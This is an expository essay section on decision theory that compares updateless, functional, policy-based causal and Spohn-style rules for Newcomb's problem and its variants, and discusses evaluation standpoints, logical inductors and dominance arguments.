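Choosing one output at a time doesn't always lead to the best plan. In the unconditional version, the predictor fills the box only for agents who one-box whatever they see. To value an output for the input "million", the algorithm has to estimate what it would return for the input "empty". If it assigns probability 1 to taking both boxes there, then returning "one box" on seeing the million is worth $10,990 and "two boxes" is worth $11,000, so it returns "two boxes". Likewise, if it assigns probability 1 to two-boxing on seeing the million, then two-boxing on seeing the empty box is worth $11,000 and one-boxing is worth $10,010. Each choice in the plan (two, two) is therefore best given the other, even though the plan (one, one) is worth $979,000 more.

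Here the algorithm gets stuck only if it is very confident about its own behaviour. A credence above about one in 98,000 that it would one-box on seeing an empty box makes one-boxing on seeing the million the better output. For one-boxing on seeing an empty box to be the better output, its credence that it would one-box on seeing the million has to exceed about one in a thousand. In other cases the algorithm can fail without being so confident. Suppose two copies of an algorithm receive the numbers 1 and 2, each must choose A or B, and both win a prize if their choices differ. Each copy might reasonably think the other equally likely to choose either letter. Then A and B have the same expected value, and if the copies break the tie in the same way, both lose.

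In 2010 Dai proposed a fix, which he named UDT1.1. The algorithm now ranks complete input-output mappings. As McAllister sets it out, it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every mapping *f* it might implement, finds the best one, *f\**, and returns *f\**(*X*) when the input *X* arrives. With the numbered copies, "A on 1, B on 2" beats every mapping that gives both copies the same letter (its mirror image does equally well, so the copies still need a shared way of breaking that tie). In the unconditional problem, (one, one) wins outright.

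None of this calculation depends on the input, so an algorithm that remembers *f\** never needs to calculate another expected utility, as McAllister notes. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* describes this rule when it identifies the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by its prior beliefs. The rule is formally very close to the cohesive rule. Dai adds a view about the placeholder, namely that a mapping bears on everything logically connected to the algorithm's outputs.

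### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett thinks that CDT is right to care only about causal effects but wrong about where the agent's choice enters the causal story. He uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate a choice, one sets a variable to some value, disregards whatever would normally have caused that value, and works out the consequences by following the arrows forward. Pearl writes this operation as "do". The arrows that matter in the standard problem form two chains:

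policy → prediction → opaque box → outcome

policy → act → outcome

A follower of CDT sets the act. No arrow leads from the act to the box, so she two-boxes. A follower of policy-based causal decision theory uses the same graph and the same arrows but sets the policy. The effects then run down both chains, so she one-boxes. The formula is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(policy = π_{D,a})) × U(o)

where π_{D,a} means being the kind of agent who performs *a* in decision problem *D*. Barnett assumes that an agent with this policy is certain to perform *a*.

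A defender of CDT may reply that an agent facing the problem can choose an act but not what kind of agent she has been all along. Barnett answers that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a problem with an act, so anyone who freely chooses an act in one problem thereby chooses the set of policies that include it. He admits that a defender of CDT can accept this and still regard the policy's effects as irrelevant to the choice.

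The policy must also be physical, since otherwise it couldn't cause anything. Barnett identifies it with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program this would be the original source code, and for a human some collection of neurons. If the universe is deterministic, its state at the Big Bang also fixes what the agent will do, but that state doesn't implement her decision procedure, so she cannot claim to be choosing it.

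With transparent boxes, she sees the contents after the policy is in place and before she acts, and the graph doesn't determine whether she should condition on that observation. If she does, she takes both boxes on seeing the million, and if she doesn't, she takes one. The same question arises in Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, where the stakes are $5 and $1,000,000. An agent who holds the coin's result fixed refuses to pay, while one who leaves it open values paying at $499,997.50 and refusing at $0.

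Barnett resolves it by adding a principle that the agent should not condition on anything she observes between the policy and the act. Under this principle, an agent who sees the million in the transparent problem should take only one box. But this verdict depends on the added principle as much as on the graph, and Barnett concedes that he knows of no compelling argument for the principle in the coin case. He supports it instead with cases in which an agent needs to make promises that others will believe.

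His policies are also narrower than the plans of the previous section, because two policies count as different only if they prescribe different acts in the problem the agent now faces. Barnett explains why with an example about a gym. Membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. You get a $100 discount if you preregistered last year, but you can't remember whether you did. The best complete plan was to preregister and then sign up, which would have left you $50 ahead. It would be foolish to sign up today merely because that was the best plan. His rule compares only signing up and not signing up. If *s* is your credence that you preregistered, signing up is worth 100*s* − 50 dollars, so you should do it only if *s* is at least a half.

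This restriction is a disadvantage in the unconditional transparent problem. An agent who sees the million chooses only what to do in that case, and has to estimate what she would have done if the box had been empty. Policy-based causal decision theory could then, like Dai's first version, in principle settle on (two, two).

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Like Dai, they treat an agent's act as the output of a function that the predictor also computes. Similarly, two working calculators show the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other, because both answers depend on the same fact of arithmetic. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if the function she is computing returned "one box", and what would happen if it returned "two boxes". In each case, she lets everything that depends on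 the output vary with it, including the prediction. She therefore one-boxes in the standard problem.

Barnett invented a pair of cases in which FDT differs from his own rule. In one, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. In the other, the professor only asks the students to build an agent that uses their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm without talking to each other. In both cases the machines play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the algorithm was on the whiteboard, it is the policy of both machines, so a machine following Barnett's rule treats the other's cooperation as an effect of its own policy and cooperates. If the students worked separately, no causal path leads from one machine's policy to the other machine, so it defects. A machine following FDT cooperates in both cases,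 because the two machines compute the same function however they were built.

An agent can use an observation in two places in such a calculation. It is the input to the function, so it determines which output she is choosing: what the function returns for "million", say, and not what it returns for "empty". She might also use it to discard every world in which she would have seen something else, in which case she takes both boxes on seeing the million. A theory's verdict on the transparent problem therefore shows where it uses the observation. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, presents FDT as meant to vindicate one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. To do that, FDT must use what the agent sees as the function's input and must not condition on it when valuing the outputs.

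Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory, did condition on observations. According to a short LessWrong entry, it is "updateful" and suits problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does with the inputs she actually gets. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the payoff after tails depends on what she would have done after heads.

FDT without conditioning gives the same result as choosing among plans whenever the agent can choose the function's outputs one at a time. She can do this in the conditional version, where she arrives at (one, two). In the unconditional version, an FDT agent who varies a single output faces the difficulty that led Dai to UDT1.1. She is guaranteed to reach (one, one) only if she varies the whole function. Writers differ on where to draw the boundary between FDT and updateless decision theory. Barnett describes a graphical form of updateless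 decision theory as the policy-based version of FDT, but reports that Ben Levinstein and Soares treat FDT as a generalisation of updateless decision theory.

FDT's main technical weakness is that it requires the agent to suppose mathematical falsehoods. If the function in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 7 is even. We have a reasonable idea of what would be different if someone had pressed another button, but it's much less clear what else would be true if a piece of mathematics had come out otherwise. Pearl's methods can be used to work out causal graphs from facts about which variables are independent of which. Barnett notes that Soares and Fallenstein found no principled way to draw the corresponding logical graph, and he thinks that the problem carries over to FDT. Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" is a name for the same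 gap. The logical connection is easy enough to trace when the predictor uses an explicit copy of the agent's program, but when the predictor is a psychologist who has studied her childhood, it is hard to say what function he is supposed to be computing.

### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also holds that only causal relations matter, but argues that followers of CDT have misapplied their own theory. An ordinary causal model of a decision includes the acts and their possible effects but leaves out what makes the agent act. The "reflexive" models in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) include the decision situation itself, meaning the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, as one of the causes of the act.

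In Barnett's account, the full graph for Newcomb's problem has arrows from the decision situation to both the act and the prediction, making it their common cause. Spohn's method reduces this graph to one the agent can use for choosing. The agent deletes the decision situation and adds arrows that preserve its influence, including one from the act to the prediction. She then applies CDT to the reduced graph in the usual way. Setting the act to one-boxing gives a prediction of one-boxing a probability of 0.99, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

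The arrow from Monday's act to Friday's prediction is a convenient stand-in for the common cause that the reduction removed. It looks like backward causation, but Spohn denies that there is any.

Spohn applies the same models to the toxin puzzle. Someone will pay you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon you seem to have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, it's hard to see how you could form the intention. Spohn argues that drinking can be rational within CDT once the model includes how intentions and beliefs cause the act.

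The obvious challenge is a case like Nozick's son, where a gene causes both the choice and the disease, yet hardly anyone thinks he should choose baseball. Spohn needs a reason to treat the decision situation differently from the gene. Barnett, who believes his own theory may be equivalent to Spohn's, offers the reason that an agent controls the decision rule that leads to her act but not her genes. However, a gene that shapes her preferences might count as part of what makes her decide as she does, and Barnett admits that the line between the decision rule and what merely influences it looks "worryingly arbitrary". This is a serious problem for both theories, because moving the line changes what they prescribe.

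Spohn's theory has no settled treatment of transparent boxes. The agent's act depends on what she sees, which depends on the prediction, so adding an arrow from the act back to the prediction would create a cycle. If she also conditions on the million she sees, she takes both boxes. Barnett finds the theory's implications unclear when the agent has already observed something that her policy might have affected.

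*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn and reaches the same conclusion in a different way. It uses arrows only for causation and adds the agent's non-causal knowledge of the case as a separate kind of connection.

### A learning agent that optimises over policies

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implement a rule of this general kind in a working program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Reinforcement learning trains software through rewards, usually on the assumption that the environment responds to the software's actions and not to its policy. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to decide when one cannot assign probabilities to every possibility. Their agent keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best.

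One of the experiments was Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, prizes of $1 and $10, and a predictor who reads the agent's policy. The agent considered a range of policies that one-box with different probabilities *x*. At accuracy *p*, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability *x*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*), so the value of a policy is

V(x) = 11 − 10p + (20p − 11)x

This rises with *x* if *p* is above 0.55 and falls if *p* is below it. The best policy is therefore to always one-box when *p* is above 0.55 and never to one-box when it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy does equally well. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy throughout.

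The result confirms little more than that the program maximises correctly. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they state that it had nothing to learn in this problem, so it didn't have to discover that its policy affected the contents of the box. Because the payoffs and accuracy were fixed, the worst-case reasoning also had no range of hypotheses to work on, and the agent simply maximised expected value over policies. The agent's choices also don't distinguish its rule from EDT, which has the same threshold. Aryal and colleagues accept that EDT one-boxes here but say it does so for the wrong reason, which is a philosophical claim that the simulation cannot test.

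A transparent version of Newcomb's problem would have been a better test. When an infra-Bayesian agent observes something, it records the value its policy would have earned in the branches that the observation ruled out, so that its evaluations after the observation stay consistent with those it made before. An ordinary learner discards that value, which would be the only reason to leave the thousand dollars when both boxes are transparent.

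### Where the rules agree and differ

At an accuracy of 0.99, the rules mostly agree because each uses 0.99 as the value of the placeholder, though for different reasons. They disagree when the connections they rely on differ. The causal form of the cohesive rule fails if the prediction was made before the agent existed, but the evidential form does not. Two identical algorithms with separate origins cooperate under FDT but not under Barnett's rule. If a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, Barnett argues that comparing policies evidentially would rule out smoking, because being a non-smoker is evidence that the agent lacks the gene, whereas comparing them causally would permit it.

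The table assumes that the evaluation point comes before the prediction. "One, two" again means taking one box on seeing the million and two on seeing an empty box.

| Rule | Opaque box | Transparent, conditional | Transparent, unconditional | What the plan influences, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive, evidential form | One | One, two | One, one | It need not influence anything, because it counts as evidence of the prediction |
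| Cohesive, causal form | One if the strategy can affect the prediction, otherwise two | One, two on the same condition, otherwise two, two | One, one on the same condition, otherwise two, two | Whatever following the strategy would cause |
| Updateless, whole mapping | One | One, two | One, one | Every computation with a logical connection to the agent's algorithm, including the predictor's model |
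| Policy-based causal | One | One, two | One, one, unless she is almost certain that she would two-box on the other observation | Everything downstream of the physical thing that implements her policy |
| Functional, one output at a time | One | One, two | One, one, with the same exception | Every computation of the same function, because they all share its output |
| Spohn's reflexive theory | One | Unsettled | Unsettled | The prediction, because the decision situation causes both it and the act |

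## Which earlier standpoint counts

The values calculated so far for the ex ante rules assume that the agent evaluates her plans before the prediction. The psychologist makes his forecast on Friday, but the evidence he uses may be much older, or even older than the agent. The answer to Newcomb's problem can change with how far back she goes to compare her plans, and with what she takes herself to know at that point.

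### Predictions from before the agent could act

Suppose the predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, reads the agent's DNA at birth and decides then whether to put the million in the opaque box. Cooper and colleagues use a case like this to distinguish valuing a plan in advance by what adopting it would cause from valuing it by what adopting it would be evidence of.

A causal valuation made at the age of twenty puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead, as CDT does, because nothing she commits herself to at that age changes what her DNA was at birth. The same is true at ten or at two. An evidential valuation at any of these ages favours one-boxing, at $990,000 against $11,000 for two-boxing, because a plan to one-box is a sign that she was born with the genes the predictor was looking for.

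Cooper and colleagues add that one could go back further, to before her birth, and imagine her choosing her own genes, including whether they will lead her to take one box. From there the causal valuation is also $990,000 against $11,000. They use the evidential valuation for their own results. They note that it matches a causal valuation made from a standpoint so early that everything connected with the plan is an effect of it.

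This variant of the problem is not unusual. Sobel's psychologist might have worked from a gene, and in Meacham's example of a CDT follower whom binding cannot help, the prediction is also made before the agent's birth. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a version it credits to Amanda Askell, in which the predictor is the agent's long-dead great-grandfather. He was right about 80 per cent of the time, and he left the two boxes in the attic for her eighteenth birthday. EDT still favours one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $800,000 against $201,000 for two-boxing. Carlsmith thinks one-boxing is correct in Newcomb's problem, but he finds two-boxing more tempting in this version when he pictures the cobwebs.

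An evidential valuation also has a cut-off, but a different one. If she takes a genetic test and learns exactly what the predictor found, her plan gives her no further evidence about the box, and two-boxing is better on either valuation.

| When she compares the plans | Causal valuation | Evidential valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Before birth, imagining that she can choose her genes | One box | One box |
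| During her life, before she learns what the predictor found | Two boxes | One box |
| After she learns what the predictor found | Two boxes | Two boxes |

For a causal valuation, then, the standpoint has to come before the facts the predictor used, but for an evidential valuation it only has to come before the agent learns what the predictor concluded from them.

Moving the causal standpoint back before birth supports one-boxing in the DNA case, but it proves too much. The son in Nozick's example would rather be a scholar, but knows that a leaning towards scholarship goes with a fatal gene. If he may begin by choosing his genes, the plan of playing baseball comes with healthy ones, so he should play baseball, a conclusion Nozick thought wild. Anyone who wants one-boxing in the DNA case and scholarship for the son has to explain why the agent may choose the gene in the first case but not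 in the second.

One option is to let the agent choose her decision theory but nothing that came before it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) builds causal models with a separate variable for the theory a person follows. He judges a theory by how people would fare if someone enforced it across a whole population, for example through education. Teaching people a theory may change what they do, but it doesn't change their genes. In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation then depends on whether the theory influences the prediction. It may well do so if the psychologist interviews people after their lessons, but it can't if he read their DNA at birth. This approach gives the sensible answer about the son, but it also recommends two-boxing in the DNA case.

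Barnett's policy-based rule probably gives the same result, since a person's DNA exists before the neurons that hold her policy. It would favour one-boxing here only if the genes counted as implementing her decision procedure.

### A causal reasoner who rewrites her own rule

A follower of CDT may realise that she would do better with another rule. If she could replace her rule at noon on Tuesday, which one would she choose?

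Suppose a predictor will examine her on Tuesday afternoon. If her new rule is to one-box against him, he will probably see this and fill the box, so at an accuracy of 0.99 one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing. If he instead examined her on Tuesday morning, nothing she does at noon can affect what he saw, so a rule of one-boxing against him would just cost her $1,000. By her own standards, the best replacement rule is therefore to one-box if the predictor's information about her comes from after noon on Tuesday, and to two-box if it comes from before.

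The date of the predictor's information matters here, not the date of the forecast. A predictor who makes his forecast on Thursday, using a brain scan from Monday, still belongs with the earlier group.

People who discuss such agents call the replacement rule "Son of CDT". *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, says that the moment of revision has "magical significance" for such an agent. Two people with the same beliefs and desires today may still choose differently in Newcomb's problem because one of them thought about decision theory a week earlier than the other.

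A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed that two convinced followers of CDT might avoid the problem by working out today, before they meet any predictor, which commitments they would like to have. Another reader, dxu, replied that they would still two-box against anyone who made his prediction before the conversation, even if he had correctly foreseen how it would end. A third, Vladimir Nesov, suggested thinking of CDT as indifference to whatever one can no longer influence, which includes more of the world as time passes. Revising one's decision rule prevents further losses but doesn't recover earlier ones.

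Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which this is expensive. An honest researcher can predict exactly what a wealthy trading program will do by reading its source code. He has a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, a program that follows CDT pays, since paying is at least $50 million cheaper than refusing.

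In the retro blackmail version, the researcher obtains the program's original code, the program then has a chance to rewrite itself, and only afterwards does he decide whether to release the virus. He can work out from the original code how the program will rewrite itself. A causal reasoner won't rewrite itself to refuse to pay, because doing so wouldn't change the code he has already read, and refusing would cost an extra $50 million if the virus came anyway. He foresees that it will remain willing to pay, so he releases the virus. If the original program had been one that would rewrite itself to refuse, he would not have released the virus.

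Followers of EDT would also revise their rule, and Soares and Fallenstein regard EDT as unstable for similar reasons. Meacham points out that a follower of EDT would, given the chance, bind herself to one-boxing before she saw the two transparent boxes. Her revision would cover predictions already made as well as new ones, provided she hadn't yet learned what they were.

The causal reasoner who revises her rule on Tuesday has in effect adopted the causal form of an ex ante rule, with Tuesday as the evaluation point. Someone who thinks Tuesday is too late needs an evaluation point that doesn't depend on when the agent happened to start thinking.

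### Priors that nobody need have held

Meacham's cohesive rule uses the agent's initial credences, and he considers three ways to understand them.

The relevant credences might be the first ones the agent ever had. He finds this uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to use her first credences rather than, say, her last. They might instead be "ur-priors", the credences that someone ought to have with no evidence at all, which he finds more attractive. Objective Bayesians think there is only one correct set of ur-priors, so everyone would compare plans using the same credences. Subjective Bayesians allow different people to have different ur-priors, so two people with the same evidence may still have different best plans. The third possibility, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

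Carlsmith is doubtful about all such standpoints. If the agent goes back to her childhood, she may choose plans based on a religion she has since rejected, and with a child's judgement. She could instead imagine a brilliant version of her childhood self, but this child mustn't know what the predictor will put in the boxes, so someone has to decide which knowledge to remove. There may also be no real moment when the agent knew the rules but not what was in the boxes. In the transparent game, for example, she might learn the rules and see the million at the same instant.

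Using a prior with no evidence avoids this last difficulty, because the agent forgets everything and so doesn't have to choose what to forget. Her plan can still specify what to do if she learns the rules, as it does for anything else she might observe.

Meacham's own test case shows how much the rule's recommendation depends on which earlier standpoint is used. If the agent starts out certain that the opaque box is empty, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,000, even under the evidential form of the rule. Two-boxing is also worth $1,000 more than one-boxing if she starts out certain that the box is full. In either case she takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does.

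The certainty is important here. A low initial credence in the million isn't enough to produce this result, since a person may think that the box is probably empty only because she expects to two-box. In general, one-boxing is the better plan when

Pr(full | one-box) − Pr(full | two-box) > 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001.

Suppose she starts with a hint about the box as well as the usual 99 per cent predictor. The hint is *L* times as likely to occur if the box is empty as if it is full and, given the contents, is independent of her plan. Then Pr(full | one-box) is 99/(99 + *L*) and Pr(full | two-box) is 1/(1 + 99*L*). The difference stays above 0.001 until *L* reaches about 98,900, so the knowledge built into her standpoint can defeat the case for one-boxing, but only when it is close to certainty.

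Whether the rule leads to two-boxing here depends on which standpoint counts. If it is her first credences, it includes the encoded knowledge, and she two-boxes. If it is a state without evidence, it excludes information about a particular box, so she sets that information aside and one-boxes. If it is the standpoint of an ideal subject "in the agent's situation", her choice depends on whether that situation includes the information.

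Meacham doesn't think the encoded case counts against his rule, because the agent never expected one-boxing to make her rich. And if she knows that the predictor's method has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, credences that settle the contents in advance don't match the chances she believes in. He would blame the credences, not the rule.

His variant formula averages over what the agent now thinks her initial credences might have been, so which of these verdicts it gives depends on how likely she thinks each starting point is. Suppose she has credence *s* that she started out certain of the contents, and otherwise thinks she started with the ordinary 99 per cent connection between plan and prediction. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing in the first case and $979,000 less in the second. It is therefore the better plan only if *s* is above 979/980, or about 99.9 per cent.

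The averaging also matters when an earlier self knew more. Meacham imagines someone who knows that a coin has landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. If she knew the result at the outset, his first formula favours betting on heads, although she cannot tell this when she bets. Under the variant, she divides her credence between having initially known that the coin landed heads and having initially known that it landed tails. If she divides it evenly, the two bets have equal value.

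### Whose desires count

An earlier self may also have wanted different things. In another of Meacham's examples, a person at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later values only money. Under his first formula, which uses her initial utilities, she should spend her life promoting happiness, even after she stops caring about it. Under the variant, which uses her current utilities, she should collect money.

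The first option can ignore everything an agent now wants. If she cared nothing for money at the outset, all plans for Newcomb's problem tie at zero, and the rule gives her no reason to one-box even if she now wants the million. The second combines her present desires with her earlier ignorance, so it no longer picks out what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, which was the idea behind the rule.

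People have often asked Meacham why an agent should act on what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she has better ones now. He answers that the question is ambiguous. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility with current credences, the objection assumes that the standard theories are right. If it means following the cohesive rule, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that only the present standpoint can matter, but it gives much less help to someone who accepts an earlier standpoint and wants to know which one to use. Meacham would have us choose by comparing each standpoint's verdicts with our intuitions about cases. But anyone who selects a prior because it yields one-boxing can't then cite that prior as a reason to one-box.

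### Ignorance of mathematics

So far the agent has had to set aside facts about genes, coins and boxes. A predictor can also make his payments depend on a mathematical fact. Carlsmith describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which the parity of a distant digit of pi replaces the coin toss.

Taking away the agent's evidence makes no difference in this case. Credences that obey the laws of probability assign 1 to every mathematical truth, however hard it is to prove. An ideal reasoner with no evidence is therefore still certain that the digit is odd, and so knows that she will be asked to pay. Paying can look like the better plan only if she compares plans from a state in which she hasn't yet calculated the digit.

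abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, works with a program that has such states. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs, by treating them as prices in a market where simple trading programs place bets. The proposal has three steps:

1. Run the inductor to an early stage, *f*(*n*), and use its probabilities at that stage to choose a plan.
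2. Let it run on to a much later stage, *n*.
3. Feed the later probabilities into the plan, and perform the act that results.

One suggestion for *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n*. In base 2, an agent that runs to stage one million would choose its plan at about stage 20. It would still use what it learns afterwards, but in the way the early plan specifies.

The method handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs an inductor only up to some intermediate stage, *g*(*n*). By stage *n* the agent can calculate exactly what the predictor did, which is equivalent to seeing inside the box. If the agent waited until then to compare its options, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would expect this. But if *f*(*n*) is early enough relative to *g*(*n*), the predictor can reproduce the agent's choice of plan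 and respond to it, so the agent does best by choosing a plan to one-box.

Choosing *f* is difficult. The inductor's probabilities at a very early stage are close to nonsense, and so are the plans that look best under them, but by a late stage the inductor has already worked out the digit of pi or the predictor's forecast. A function that grows more slowly handles more of these problems in the long run, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible plans. abramdemski regards this as a trade-off, calls the method "a dirty trick", and offers no principled way to choose the function.

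In one example, an agent's creator wants flowers planted, reads the agent's code, and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. At a stage where the agent doesn't yet know whether it exists, planting is therefore the better plan. But if its starting assumptions include axioms about itself, or data from its senses, there is no such stage. The example has the same structure as Meacham's encoded box, with the agent's existence in place of the million.

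Some failures don't depend on the timing. In the Troll Bridge problem, staying put is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses as one of the random trials it uses for learning. According to a proof sketch in the same post, which abramdemski had not checked in detail, the agent eventually convinces itself that crossing is bad. A slower *f* delays this but doesn't prevent it.

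Several readers looked for a way round the trade-off. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could identify and settle such problems at the very beginning. The reply was that its first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo proposed adding a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto objected that each added layer gives more protection against learning too much, but also leaves more of the decision to a reasoner who knows very little. He considers the problem unsolvable in general, because the agent decides too early if it hasn't learned enough and too late if it has learned too much. To know in advance which information to learn before deciding and which to avoid, it would have to have thought it all through already or be lucky in where it started.

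### Earlier means wider but vaguer

The same trade-off applies to ordinary facts. If an agent judges her plan from an earlier standpoint, the plan covers more predictions, but she has less information about which predictors she will meet.

Suppose there is a second predictor, a collector of human types, who never shows anyone any boxes. He pays $1,000,000 to people he expects would take both transparent boxes if they saw the million, and he too is right 99 per cent of the time. Let *w* be the agent's credence, at her evaluation point, that she lives in a world with the usual predictor of the conditional version, and *v* her credence that she lives in one with the collector. Planning to one-box on seeing the million gains her $979,010 in the first world and loses her $980,000 in the second. It is the better plan only if *w* exceeds *v* by more than about 0.1 per cent.

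Someone who compares plans after hearing the usual rules, and knows there is no collector, can set *v* at zero, but someone who starts with no evidence can't. Before she has learned anything about the possible predictors, she needs a reason to think the usual one more probable than the collector, and more probable than each of the others who might reward or punish what she would do in front of the boxes.

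Carlsmith makes a similar point about a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $10,000 once they arrive. Paying is clearly the better plan when judged from the desert. But refusing the lift might be the best plan when judged from before she set out, if knowing that she would refuse would have put her younger self off a foolish trip. Carlsmith says he has no idea what the best plan would be from the standpoint of a soul who doesn't yet know what sort of world it will enter.

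## Dominance among acts and dominance among plans

Someone who follows an ex ante rule may turn down $1,000 that she can see, even though she will get the million dollars beside it either way. She seems to break one of the simplest principles of choice, that nobody should pick an option if another is better however things stand. Whether she does depends on whether her options are acts or plans, and on which facts count as "how things stand".

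### The argument for taking both boxes

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out the usual case for two-boxing as an argument from dominance. It has three premises.

1. Your choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box.
2. Whatever is in that box, you end up $1,000 richer if you take both boxes than if you take one.
3. If one option is better than another in every possible state, and your choice has no influence on which state you are in, you should prefer the better option.

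Everyone who accepts the psychologist's thousand dollars ends up a thousand dollars richer than if they had refused it, so you should take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is. Greene thinks arguments of this kind "leave no room for doubt" about what an act achieves.

The third premise would be false without its clause about influence. It would support a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he passes and also if he fails, even though studying affects whether he passes. The requirement that the options not influence the states is the independence condition on states.

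Greene notes that followers of CDT and EDT read this condition differently. CDT requires the states to be causally independent of the acts, while EDT requires them to be evidentially independent, so that each state has the same probability whichever act the agent performs. The contents of the opaque box meet the causal condition but not the evidential one, because one-boxing is good evidence that the million is there. A follower of EDT can therefore reject the argument without rejecting dominance altogether.

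Schmidtz and Wright suggest checking, before relying on dominance, whether the possible states of the world can be divided so that no state's probability depends on the act and one act is best in every state. Newcomb's problem can look quite different depending on how the states are divided.

### Dividing the states by the predictor's success

The states can be defined by whether the predictor was right about you rather than by what is in the box. The four payoffs stay the same, but the two in the bottom row swap places.

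| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing is $999,000 ahead if the predictor is right, and two-boxing is $1,001,000 ahead if he is wrong. Neither dominates, so the predictor's accuracy matters, and one-boxing has the higher average payoff when that accuracy is above 0.5005.

A causal theorist will not accept this table as a description of Monday's choice. Suppose the psychologist has already deposited the million. If you refuse the bill, he was right, and if you accept it, he was wrong, so your act helps determine which column you are in. His success is evidentially but not causally independent of your act, whereas the contents of the account are causally but not evidentially independent of it. Each side can therefore say that the other has divided up the states wrongly.

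Schmidtz and Wright agree with the causal theorist as long as they are sure about the causal structure, but they would take one box if they could not rule out that their choice influenced the prediction. With their figure of 90 per cent accuracy, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Suppose influence would produce these averages, and two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead without it. One-boxing then has the higher expected payoff if their credence in influence is above one in 800. They would switch to two boxes if the opaque box became transparent, because they would then be confident that its contents did not depend on their choice.

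The agent can also compare plans on Friday morning, before the prediction. The first premise of the dominance argument is false of plans, because the one she adopts that morning can influence what the psychologist pays in that afternoon. But the success of his prediction can be independent of her plan, both causally and evidentially. For example, if he makes mistakes only because his instrument reverses one reading in a hundred at random, her plan neither affects the instrument nor gives her evidence about it. Followers of CDT and EDT can then both use the table above, in which neither plan dominates.

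Some predictors may be better at predicting one-boxers than two-boxers. In that case, a state should specify what the predictor would do in response to each plan. A simple example is Cooper and colleagues' coin-tossing predictor, who either acts at random or simulates the agent.

| Plan | Fills it regardless (probability 1/4) | Leaves it empty regardless (1/4) | Simulates her (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
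| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in the first two columns and would dominate if they were the only ones, but it is $999,000 behind in the last column. One-boxing is the better plan whenever the probability of a simulation is above one in a thousand, no matter how often the predictor fills the box in the other cases.

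### Better after every observation, worse beforehand

Transparent boxes create a sharper conflict, because the agent learns which state she is in before she acts. She sees either the million or an empty box, and in both cases taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one. Yet at an accuracy of 0.99, the plan of always taking both boxes has an expected value of only $11,000 before the prediction. The best plan is worth $990,010 in the conditional version and $990,000 in the unconditional one.

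The principle that fails here is a tempting one: *if an act would be better than its alternative after each thing I might learn, then the plan of performing that act whatever I learn is better now.* In the earlier notation, it is the step from

EU(two-box | *o*) > EU(one-box | *o*) for every observation *o*

to

V(two, two) > V(one, one).

The value of a plan is an average over observations, and the probability of an observation can depend on the plan. Always two-boxing gives the agent the better prize after each observation, but it gives her the poor observation 99 times in a hundred. Similarly, one hospital can have a higher survival rate than another among both mild and severe cases but a lower rate overall, because it admits more of the severe ones.

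The step is safe under the two assumptions that earlier made plans and acts agree. The first assumption fails here because the plan changes the probability of each observation.

A different dominance principle survives: *if one plan does at least as well as another in every state, and better in some state with positive probability, and the plans leave the probabilities of the states unchanged, then it is the better plan.* The proof is short. If the states *s* have the same probabilities under every plan, then

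V(π) = Σ Pr(s) × u(π, s).

Raising one of the utilities without lowering any other raises the sum, so a plan with the highest ex ante value is never dominated in this sense.

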